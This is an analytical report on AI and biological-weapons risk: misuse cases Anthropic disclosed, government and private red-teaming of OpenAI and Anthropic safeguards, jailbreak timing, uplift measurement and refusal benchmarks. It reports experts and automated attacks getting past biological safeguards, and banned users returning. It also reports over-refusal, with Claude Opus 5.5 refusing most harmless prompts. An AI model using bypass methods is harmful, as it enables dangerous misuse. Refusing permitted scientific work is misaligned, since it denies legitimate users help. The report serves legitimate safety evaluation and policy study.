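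Claude's help may not have made much difference. A scientist who can run a virology project can usually write a grant application, so Claude would mainly have saved time. Anthropic said that its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were "well below the threshold" at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. Its decision to put stronger protections on Opus 4 concerned a different group, people with only a basic technical education.

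Anthropic says it can no longer give that assurance for its newer models. It has therefore restricted a wide range of dual-use biology questions on models such as Claude Fable 5, whereas its older safeguards aimed mostly to keep novices from recreating known weapons. None of the five cases involved Fable or the more powerful Mythos models.

### How outsiders read the cases

Reactions ranged from alarm to suspicion of the company. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, feared that advanced models could let bad actors "hide in plain sight" behind research that looks legitimate. Kaelber (2026) wrote in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that the disclosure had intensified the debate over whether to slow AI down. A Japanese MIT Technology Review article that also mentions Anthropic's findings, *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), reports that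 quite a few scientists consider the existing protections sufficient.

Barmann wondered whether the report was partly public relations. A report about threats Anthropic had caught was convenient, because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and one of its researchers had resigned two days earlier, warning that AI could kill everyone. But Anthropic also told investors in the report that banned users had come back within days, which a company interested only in its image would probably have left out.

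How suspicious the users' behaviour was depends on what harmless scientists in the same position would do. A scientist in a blocked region has to hide their location to use Claude, so hiding it is very weak evidence of bad intent. Hiding the purpose of the work is more worrying, but someone whose legitimate questions keep getting refused might do that too.

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 scientists doing such work has harmful aims, that all of those hide their purpose, and that 10% of the harmless ones do as well. The chance that someone who hides the purpose is harmful is then

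0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.1) ≈ 1%

With these invented figures, the concealment makes harm about ten times as likely, but the person is still almost certainly harmless. A link to a military programme would raise the starting probability a lot. If that starting probability were 1 in 10, the concealment would raise the probability of harm to about 53%. To judge the cases, readers would therefore most need the information about institutions and countries that Anthropic withheld.

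Five cases also can't show how common such use is. Anthropic sees only the cases its systems detect among its own users. A state laboratory that runs an open-weight model on its own computers would never appear in a company's report.

Even so, the cases are some of the first public evidence about who seeks this kind of help, and the people in them don't look like the novices whom company thresholds mostly describe. This fits Lentzos's view better than McCallum's. But it may be partly because scientists are easier to notice, since a long project leaves more traces than a few questions from a beginner who gives up.

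Anthropic concluded that it would have to verify users by checking their accounts and institutions, and keep data long enough to identify misuse. These checks would help more against someone posing as a scientist than against a real scientist at a real institution whose government wants the work for a bad reason.

Panjabi, the White House's senior biosecurity official under President Biden, rejected both panic and reassurance. A model that can write a protocol still can't supply the DNA, the equipment or the laboratory. But he thought it was a mistake to wait for warnings and then argue about what they meant. In 2023, when bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in Cambodia, officials had already agreed that sustained spread between people would trigger action. They checked for it, did not find it, and did not brief the president. Panjabi wants similar triggers for AI, agreed in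 advance.

| Warning sign | Response Panjabi wants |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to need an expert's judgement | Independent red-teaming of models before release |
| Someone orders a worrying AI-generated sequence from a DNA supplier or runs it through an automated laboratory | Watermarks and tracing tools for biological design systems |
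| Proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work | Wider screening by DNA suppliers, remote laboratories and makers of benchtop machines |

Agreeing on triggers in advance is a good idea, but these need work. The first may already have happened, depending on how one reads it, since UK AISI reported in 2025 that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. Without tracing tools, nobody would know that a sequence came from an AI system, so the response to the second trigger has to come before the trigger itself.

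Others want governments to make more of these judgements. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told Axios that the public needs to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful models for severe national-security risks. CAISI's agreements partly meet that need, but reviews can't reassure people much when their rules and results are secret.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the UN Security Council to back a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids countries to make or obtain such weapons, with or without AI. Detecting violations is the harder problem. A UN working group on strengthening the convention was due to meet in Geneva from 7 to 11 December 2026.

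### NIST's draft on measuring uplift

Much of this argument would be easier to settle if testers measured uplift in the same way. On 24 November, NIST announced the US government's attempt at common guidance, a draft titled *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801). It extends a series that began with narrower subjects. An earlier draft, AI 800-2, covers automated benchmarks for language models and agents, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presented it as a step towards consistent practices that testers could adopt voluntarily. AI 800-3 covers the statistical analysis of results.

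The move from benchmarks to uplift matters for biology because a benchmark measures only the model, and the 2025 computer-based trial found that people using a model can do much worse than the model alone.

Uplift studies have differed most awkwardly in their choice of baseline. Besides the fixed baselines that OpenAI and Anthropic use (the tools of 2021 and 2023), testers could choose today's internet, which includes free chatbots and open-weight models. Suppose that 5% of novices succeed at a task with the tools of 2021, 10% with everything freely available now, and 12% with a new model. The relative uplift is

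compared with 2021: 12 ÷ 5 = 2.4

compared with today: 12 ÷ 10 = 1.2

A company could accurately report either number. Guidance that got testers to report both would remove a lot of confusion at little cost.

A common method could also prevent some mistakes by requiring testers to check their thresholds against the comparison group's likely score before starting, and to state the smallest effect their study could reliably detect.

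The comment period runs into 2027, so the final version will come too late for any model released in 2026.

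## How far government findings changed developer safeguards

Between 2023 and 2026 governments warned about AI and biological weapons, tested models and passed laws. Over the same years, the leading developers built much stronger biological safeguards. The second trend didn't necessarily follow from the first, because models were also getting better at biology, which gave companies their own reason to act. Four tests help to tell influence from coincidence:

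- A developer changed its safeguards after officials had made a finding.
- The developer named that finding as a reason for the change.
- Officials reported a specific flaw, and the developer repaired it.
- Developers that governments have tested behave differently from those they have not.

A safeguard change that follows a government report is weak evidence that the report caused it, because developers change their safeguards so often that some change will follow almost any report. A developer's own statement of why it made the change is better evidence, though a company may credit officials to please them or leave them out to look independent. A change that fixes a specific flaw described in the report is hard to explain except as a response to it. Comparing tested developers with untested ones would be very convincing if governments chose at random which ones to test, but developers mostly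 volunteer for testing.

A finding here is something officials learned by testing or investigating. Pledges and laws can also change what companies do, but a government can obtain a pledge without finding anything, as the White House did in 2023.

### Flaws that government testers found

Government influence is clearest in the fixes OpenAI and Anthropic described on 12 September 2025. UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards that May and continued through the release of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The two teams met about once a week, and UK AISI retested prototypes after OpenAI strengthened them. After working through more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, OpenAI changed the engineering of its products, fixed how it enforced its rules, and trained its classifiers further.

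CAISI and UK AISI also tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and found weaknesses both before and after release (Anthropic, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, 2025). Anthropic patched some of these individually, but one finding exposed a broader kind of weakness, which led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards.

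OpenAI and Anthropic gave the testers much more access than an attacker would have. OpenAI supplied unreleased prototypes, versions of its models with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of its monitoring system. Anthropic let testers see its classifiers' scores directly. This access made the testing faster, but without it, a real attacker would have found some of the flaws much harder to discover.

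The companies made the repairs after the testers reported their findings, the repairs matched specific reports, and the companies credited the testers. However, nearly all the evidence comes from organisations that benefit from a success story, because it makes the companies look responsible and the testers look useful. NIST cited the two companies' posts as describing "concrete security improvements" that resulted from CAISI's work, and UK AISI also welcomed them. But the companies also admitted that officials had repeatedly bypassed their safeguards, which is somewhat embarrassing, so their accounts are probably accurate in outline.

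CAISI's effect on OpenAI's biological safeguards is less clear. OpenAI credited CAISI with finding two flaws that could have let an attacker take control of a user's ChatGPT agent session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, but they were unrelated to biology. CAISI had also spent more than a year evaluating the chemistry and biology capabilities of OpenAI's models, but OpenAI described no change resulting from that work.

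### From ten minutes to seven hours

The best public measurement of progress comes from the report that UK AISI published in December 2025. It compared two leading systems released six months apart. One of the institute's experts needed only 10 minutes to find a method that reliably got forbidden biological answers from the earlier system, because a publicly known weakness was enough. The later system took more than seven hours and required a new method. Seven hours is 420 minutes, so the ratio is

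420 ÷ 10 = 42

or roughly 40-fold. UK AISI expected that a novice would need far longer.

The figure doesn't show how much of the improvement came from government testing. UK AISI named neither system, so they may have come from different companies. It attributed the improvement to extra layers of protection and faster repairs at several companies, and did not estimate its own contribution. Progress was also uneven, and basic methods that anyone could find still got past the safeguards on some very recent systems. UK AISI measured how readily a system answered, not whether the answers were correct or a novice could use them.

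Whether seven hours is a lot depends on the attacker. A novice working alone might never get past the safeguards, but a group that already had such an expert would need about 0.35% of a year of full-time work (about 2,000 hours) to do it.

Getting caught may be a bigger obstacle than the time. OpenAI had switched off its account bans for UK AISI's testers. Near the end of the work, developing a method that beat all the layers set off a large number of automatic flags, which would probably have got an ordinary user banned. Suppose each failed attempt carries a 2% chance of a ban (an invented figure). The chance of making 100 attempts without one is then

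0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

A ban may only delay a determined user, though. Some of the people whom Anthropic banned in 2026 were back within days.

UK AISI's later findings were less encouraging. In February 2026 it announced an automated attack that worked against even the best-defended systems. The hours an expert needs to break a safeguard are a worse measure of safety when a computer does most of the searching for attacks. That May, UK AISI's testers got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). That test covered cyber safeguards, so it doesn't show whether biological ones had become weaker or stronger. UK AISI doesn't seem to have published a newer figure for biology.

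### Whether the companies would have found the flaws anyway

People outside government also tested developers' safeguards. OpenAI counted more than 5,000 hours of such testing across three campaigns. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, found serious weaknesses in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, including those against CBRN misuse, and worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to reduce the risk, according to its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025).

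A more recent case suggests that private testing, like government testing, can lead a developer to fix its safeguards. SecureBio got access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, three weeks before its release. An early version refused only 2.1% of a set of high-risk requests when OpenAI's separate biological classifiers were switched off, whereas earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI on 30 October, and OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Versions with the full safeguards had refused every request throughout, so the gap was in a backup layer.

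The overlap between the testers' findings would show how much the government ones added. Suppose UK AISI found 12 flaws, a private group independently found 10, and 6 were the same. UK AISI would then have contributed 6 that the private group missed. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws there were altogether:

12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Together the two groups would have found 16 flaws and missed about 4. This method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, but two teams will tend to find the same easy ones. The estimate would still be informative, but the companies have not published how many flaws both groups found.

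Anthropic says that public bounty programmes bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams with long and deep access can find subtler problems. This is a plausible reason to think the government teams found flaws that others would have missed. UK AISI's work with OpenAI lasted months and covered several products. Developers would probably have fixed some of the flaws anyway, but later, and perhaps after someone had exploited them.

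### The threshold decisions of 2025

The evidence that government assessments led developers to repair existing safeguards is much stronger than the evidence that these assessments caused Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to conclude in 2025 that their models might be dangerous enough to need safeguards.

The published government findings came before the new safeguards but gave little cause for alarm. In the joint reports of late 2024, the American results showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 doing worse than experts at planning laboratory work. OpenAI must have started building its new safeguards before UK AISI reported any flaws in them, because the institute was testing prototypes.

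None of the three companies publicly named a government finding as a reason either, though companies can credit governments when they want to. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public private partnership* describes how Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration built a classifier to detect nuclear misuse, which Anthropic then used on real conversations. Nothing comparable links a government agency to the decisions on biology.

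Officials could have had more influence than anyone has disclosed. UK AISI withheld its biology findings on both models from the public in late 2024 but shared its early results with the developers. It later revealed that models had first written feasible laboratory protocols at about that time. If the private reports contained this result, they may have worried the companies more than anything the institutes published. Anthropic also said that CAISI and UK AISI had pointed out where its threat models might need more evidence. This feedback had some influence on how Anthropic thinks about risk, but it was far from causing the company to activate its stronger protections.

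The US government had a stronger influence on developers in June 2026. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the government barred people who were not US citizens from using it, because of national-security concerns about its cyber abilities. Anthropic could not separate citizens from non-citizens, so it suspended the model for everyone. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after working with Anthropic on a system to detect and block attempts to get past the safeguards. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request, reportedly for similar reasons.

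Even in Fable's case, the government applied the pressure, but Amazon had reportedly discovered the flaw in the safeguards. The concern was about hacking. No government is publicly known to have restricted a general-purpose model because of its own findings about biology.

### Other explanations for those decisions

The companies' own tests best explain when safeguards changed, since all three companies acted when a new model came too close to a threshold they had set in advance.

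Independent benchmarks are hard to separate from this explanation because the companies used them in their own tests. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, became public a month before Anthropic acted. SecureBio, which helped develop the test, probably did more than any government to shape the published evidence the companies relied on.

Public pledges may explain why some companies had frameworks at all. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the 2023 commitments. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI at 83% and Apple at 13%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

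Those numbers measure what companies had made public by the end of 2024, which may be a lot less than what they had done. Companies have good reasons not to publish details of how they guard their model weights, and some signatories hardly develop models of their own. A company could also score well by describing what it was already doing, and Wang and colleagues pointed out that the public record doesn't show whether the pledges changed companies' behavior.

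Competition could weaken or strengthen safeguards. A company that adds strict ones risks losing customers to a rival that answers more questions. But once Anthropic had activated its protections in May 2025, a rival with an equally capable model would have looked reckless without any. OpenAI and Google made their own announcements within about ten weeks. They may have been imitating Anthropic, or the three companies may have reached similar abilities at about the same time. OpenAI had already warned in June that its next models would probably reach its threshold, and that warning is better explained by its tests than by imitation.

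Fear of liability is a plausible motive for adding safeguards, but it is nearly impossible to test. A company would struggle to defend itself in court if its own records showed that a model was close to a danger threshold, it released the model without protections, and someone then used it in an attack. No company gave this as a reason, but companies would be unlikely to say so publicly even if it were true.

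Upcoming laws probably influenced what companies wrote down more than what they concluded about particular models. The European code and the duties behind it arrived close to the OpenAI and Google announcements but after Anthropic's, and California's law came after all three. Neither law sets a danger score against which a company could have judged its model. But *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) notes that the European duties put developers under growing pressure to formalise and standardise how they analyse risk. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* asks for federal legislation to incorporate the approaches of existing state laws, and for the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems.

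Together, these explanations can account for the safeguards largely without a government finding. Pledges and expected laws encouraged companies to write down thresholds, and the companies' own tests, some bought from outsiders, showed when a model was approaching one. Government testers then helped make the resulting safeguards harder to bypass.

### Promises kept and promises loosened

Eight of the 20 companies that eventually signed the Seoul commitments had not published a framework by November 2025, nine months after the deadline, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight included all three of the Chinese signatories the paper names, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI. Publishing a framework was one of the easier parts of the commitments, which suggests that governments did not have a large effect on what companies did.

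Twelve companies had published frameworks, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, Cohere and the Emirati company G42. Some are much more substantial than others. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

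Aviation has had decades to develop its methods, so it is more useful to compare AI companies with what their peers have already achieved. A company that matched the best practice among its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance, where matching the best practices would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%. Seven of the twelve frameworks received no points for involving internal auditors.

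Vague wording accounts for many of the low scores. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. The frameworks use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms, and phrases such as "may consider" instead of saying what the company will do. The Seoul commitments were similarly vague, so governments that wanted precise promises had given companies few examples to follow.

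The scores rate written commitments, which Stelling and colleagues warned may not reflect actual practice. A company with a weak framework could still have strong biological filters. They also cautioned that they had judged whether commitments were present, not how good they were.

Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions to developers' safety commitments made them less specific or less demanding without a clear justification. For example, OpenAI's 2025 framework revision removed one biological capability from the Critical level: enabling anyone to create a known threat. Anthropic also weakened its safety commitments in early 2026 as competition increased, according to FoxxeLabs' *Anthropic Weakens Safety Commitments as Competitive Pressures Mount, While Cross-Industry Collaboration Advances*.

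A company can loosen its written commitments without loosening its safeguards. In 2026, for example, Anthropic restricted more biology questions on its newest models than it ever had before. But looser commitments make it harder for outsiders to hold a company to its current practice. Under several frameworks, companies also measure risk relative to what competitors have released. If every company does this, one careless release could lower the standard for all of them.

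### What companies report about their tests

Governments and outside experts can judge a company's conclusions only if it explains its tests. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for explaining chemical and biological benchmarks. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Under the standard, a developer would state, for example, how many questions a test contains, which safeguards were active, how human experts scored, and what result would change the company's conclusion. If details are too sensitive to publish, the developer can show them to an outside body, such as the government institute UK AISI, and publish that body's confirmation.

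*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 with this standard. All three predate the standard, so they show ordinary practice rather than failure to follow it. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, including 8 that were fully met. No report met the other 7, even partly. None included a sample question, a full account of how testers had tried to draw out the model's abilities, or specific conditions that would disprove the company's conclusions.

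| Report | Criteria at least partly met on one of its tests |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 11 of 20 on one laboratory-protocol test, 8 of 22 on another test |
| Anthropic's Claude 4 | 11 of 23 at best |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 at best |

Missing details can change how a result looks. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and may have equalled them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test that asks for a single correct choice. On the harder version SecureBio recommends, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI's figures alone therefore showed no progress from o1 to o3.

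The online commentary *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* found that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence that their biological safeguards were fairly robust. It also found that Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing about its safeguards, and that xAI had mentioned filters without explaining what they did or how well they worked.

Reed and colleagues chose three companies that were among the most open. Some others had published no report on their leading models, or too little about biology for a useful comparison. The full range among developers is therefore wider than the table shows.

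### What models refuse

SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark tests how models behave instead of reviewing documents. Fifteen experts with PhDs wrote its 542 prompts, which Marshall and colleagues divide into three groups. A model should refuse to answer 249 of them for ordinary users because the answers could contribute to a catastrophe. It should answer another 149, on dual-use research, only for verified scientists. The other 144 are harmless, though some come close to dangerous subjects, and a model should answer them for everyone.

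SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports results for 52 models from ten developers. The share of dangerous prompts refused ranged from under 10% to almost all. A handful of highly capable closed models had the highest refusal rates, and no open-weight model refused as many as half. Nearly every model answered nearly all the harmless prompts, and the lowest rate was 75%.

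SecureBio now repeats the test regularly, and SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that the results don't stay still.

| Model | When | Dangerous prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | During work on the first paper | 46%, then 74% | Little change |
| Grok 4.7 | October to November 2026 | 88.5%, then about 80% | Slight rise, to between 97% and 99% |
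| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29 October to 5 November 2026 | About 99% throughout | 37.3%, then 56.7% |

Claude Opus 5.5 answered far fewer harmless prompts than any model in the first study. It refused about 90 of the 144 in late October and about 62 a week later. Anthropic said it had been reducing false alarms, which is consistent with the drop. Opus 5.5 is among the best models at refusing dangerous requests, but its refusals also seriously hindered scientists doing harmless work.

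None of the companies publicly linked these shifts to a government finding, and such frequent changes show how misleading the order of events can be. If a developer adjusts its safeguards once a month on average, at random times, the chance of at least one change in the month after any given government report is

1 − e⁻¹ ≈ 63%

even if nobody at the company has read it.

BioTIER is also limited as a measure of safety because it asks questions directly and doesn't test how well a model's safeguards withstand determined attempts to bypass them. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) covers such attempts. In its July tests, the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood them, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not.

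Other developers have started to use BioTIER in their own reports. The *Beam Model Technical Report* compares 13 models and ranks Beam second, with 64.6% of the dangerous prompts refused. Claude Opus 5.5 refuses about 99%, so the ranking depends a lot on which models the developer includes. Even so, companies are adopting an independent benchmark without a government ordering them to.

### Which developers accept testing

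OpenAI and Anthropic gave government testers deep access to their safeguards in 2025, and a year later their models did best against FAR.AI's attacks. But the two companies already differed from other developers before that testing. Both wrote frameworks in 2023, before UK AISI had published any test results. Both were also among the top six companies in Wang and colleagues' scores, which used information up to the end of 2024, months before UK AISI started its work on OpenAI's biological safeguards.

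Suppose that careful companies would score 80 out of 100 for their safeguards without government testing and careless ones would score 30. If testing adds 5 points and only the careful companies accept it, the gap between the groups is

(80 + 5) − 30 = 55

and only 5 of those points come from testing. A simple comparison would credit the government with all 55. The numbers are invented, but UK AISI's own findings support the idea behind them. The institute concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them. Differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in how well models resisted attacks.

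There is also no clean comparison group of untested developers. Google DeepMind let outsiders test models with the filters turned down as early as 2024, yet its biology reports in 2025 were the least detailed of the three that Reed and colleagues examined. UK AISI expanded its work with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and began working with Microsoft in May 2026. Microsoft also agreed to work with NIST on better methods for adversarial testing, according to its *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026). Chinese developers are the main group outside these arrangements, but they differ in many other ways, and several publish their models' weights.

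Following one company over time avoids part of this problem, because a permanent difference between careful and careless companies can't explain an improvement within one of them. OpenAI reported that, in UK AISI's view, OpenAI's full system of safeguards was "substantially strengthened" while the two worked together. But OpenAI was also doing its own testing over those months, so the improvement is an upper limit on what the government contributed.

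Even one of the most cooperative developers can decide to skip voluntary testing. Ticong (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic did not let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in 2026. Only selected American organisations could use the model, which shares its underlying system with the more restricted Claude Fable 5.1. UK AISI had been able to test the earlier Mythos 5 under similar limits, so the reason for the change is unclear. Neither side said that their cooperation had ended. But testing before release matters most for repairs, because the developer can fix a flaw before users find it.

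Assessors who work inside companies could supply some of the missing evidence. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff members from METR, a non-profit tester formerly called ARC Evals, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

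None of the four specialises in biology, so they probably won't replace SecureBio or UK AISI as testers of biological safeguards, but they might see internal discussions that outsiders can't. If their access covers release decisions, they could establish whether a government report changed anyone's mind, how quickly the company repaired a flaw, and whether managers overruled their own safety staff. Selection remains a problem, since Anthropic and OpenAI invited them in.

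Compulsory testing would address selection more directly. The European Commission can now test a general-purpose model whether or not its developer volunteers. FAR.AI announced in *From Discovery to Deployment* that it, SaferAI and SecureBio will assess CBRN risks for the Commission. The three groups also produced the attack tests, the framework scores and BioTIER, so their work for the Commission won't be fully independent of the comparisons above. But it could cover developers that would never have agreed to a test, and show whether they fix the problems testers find.
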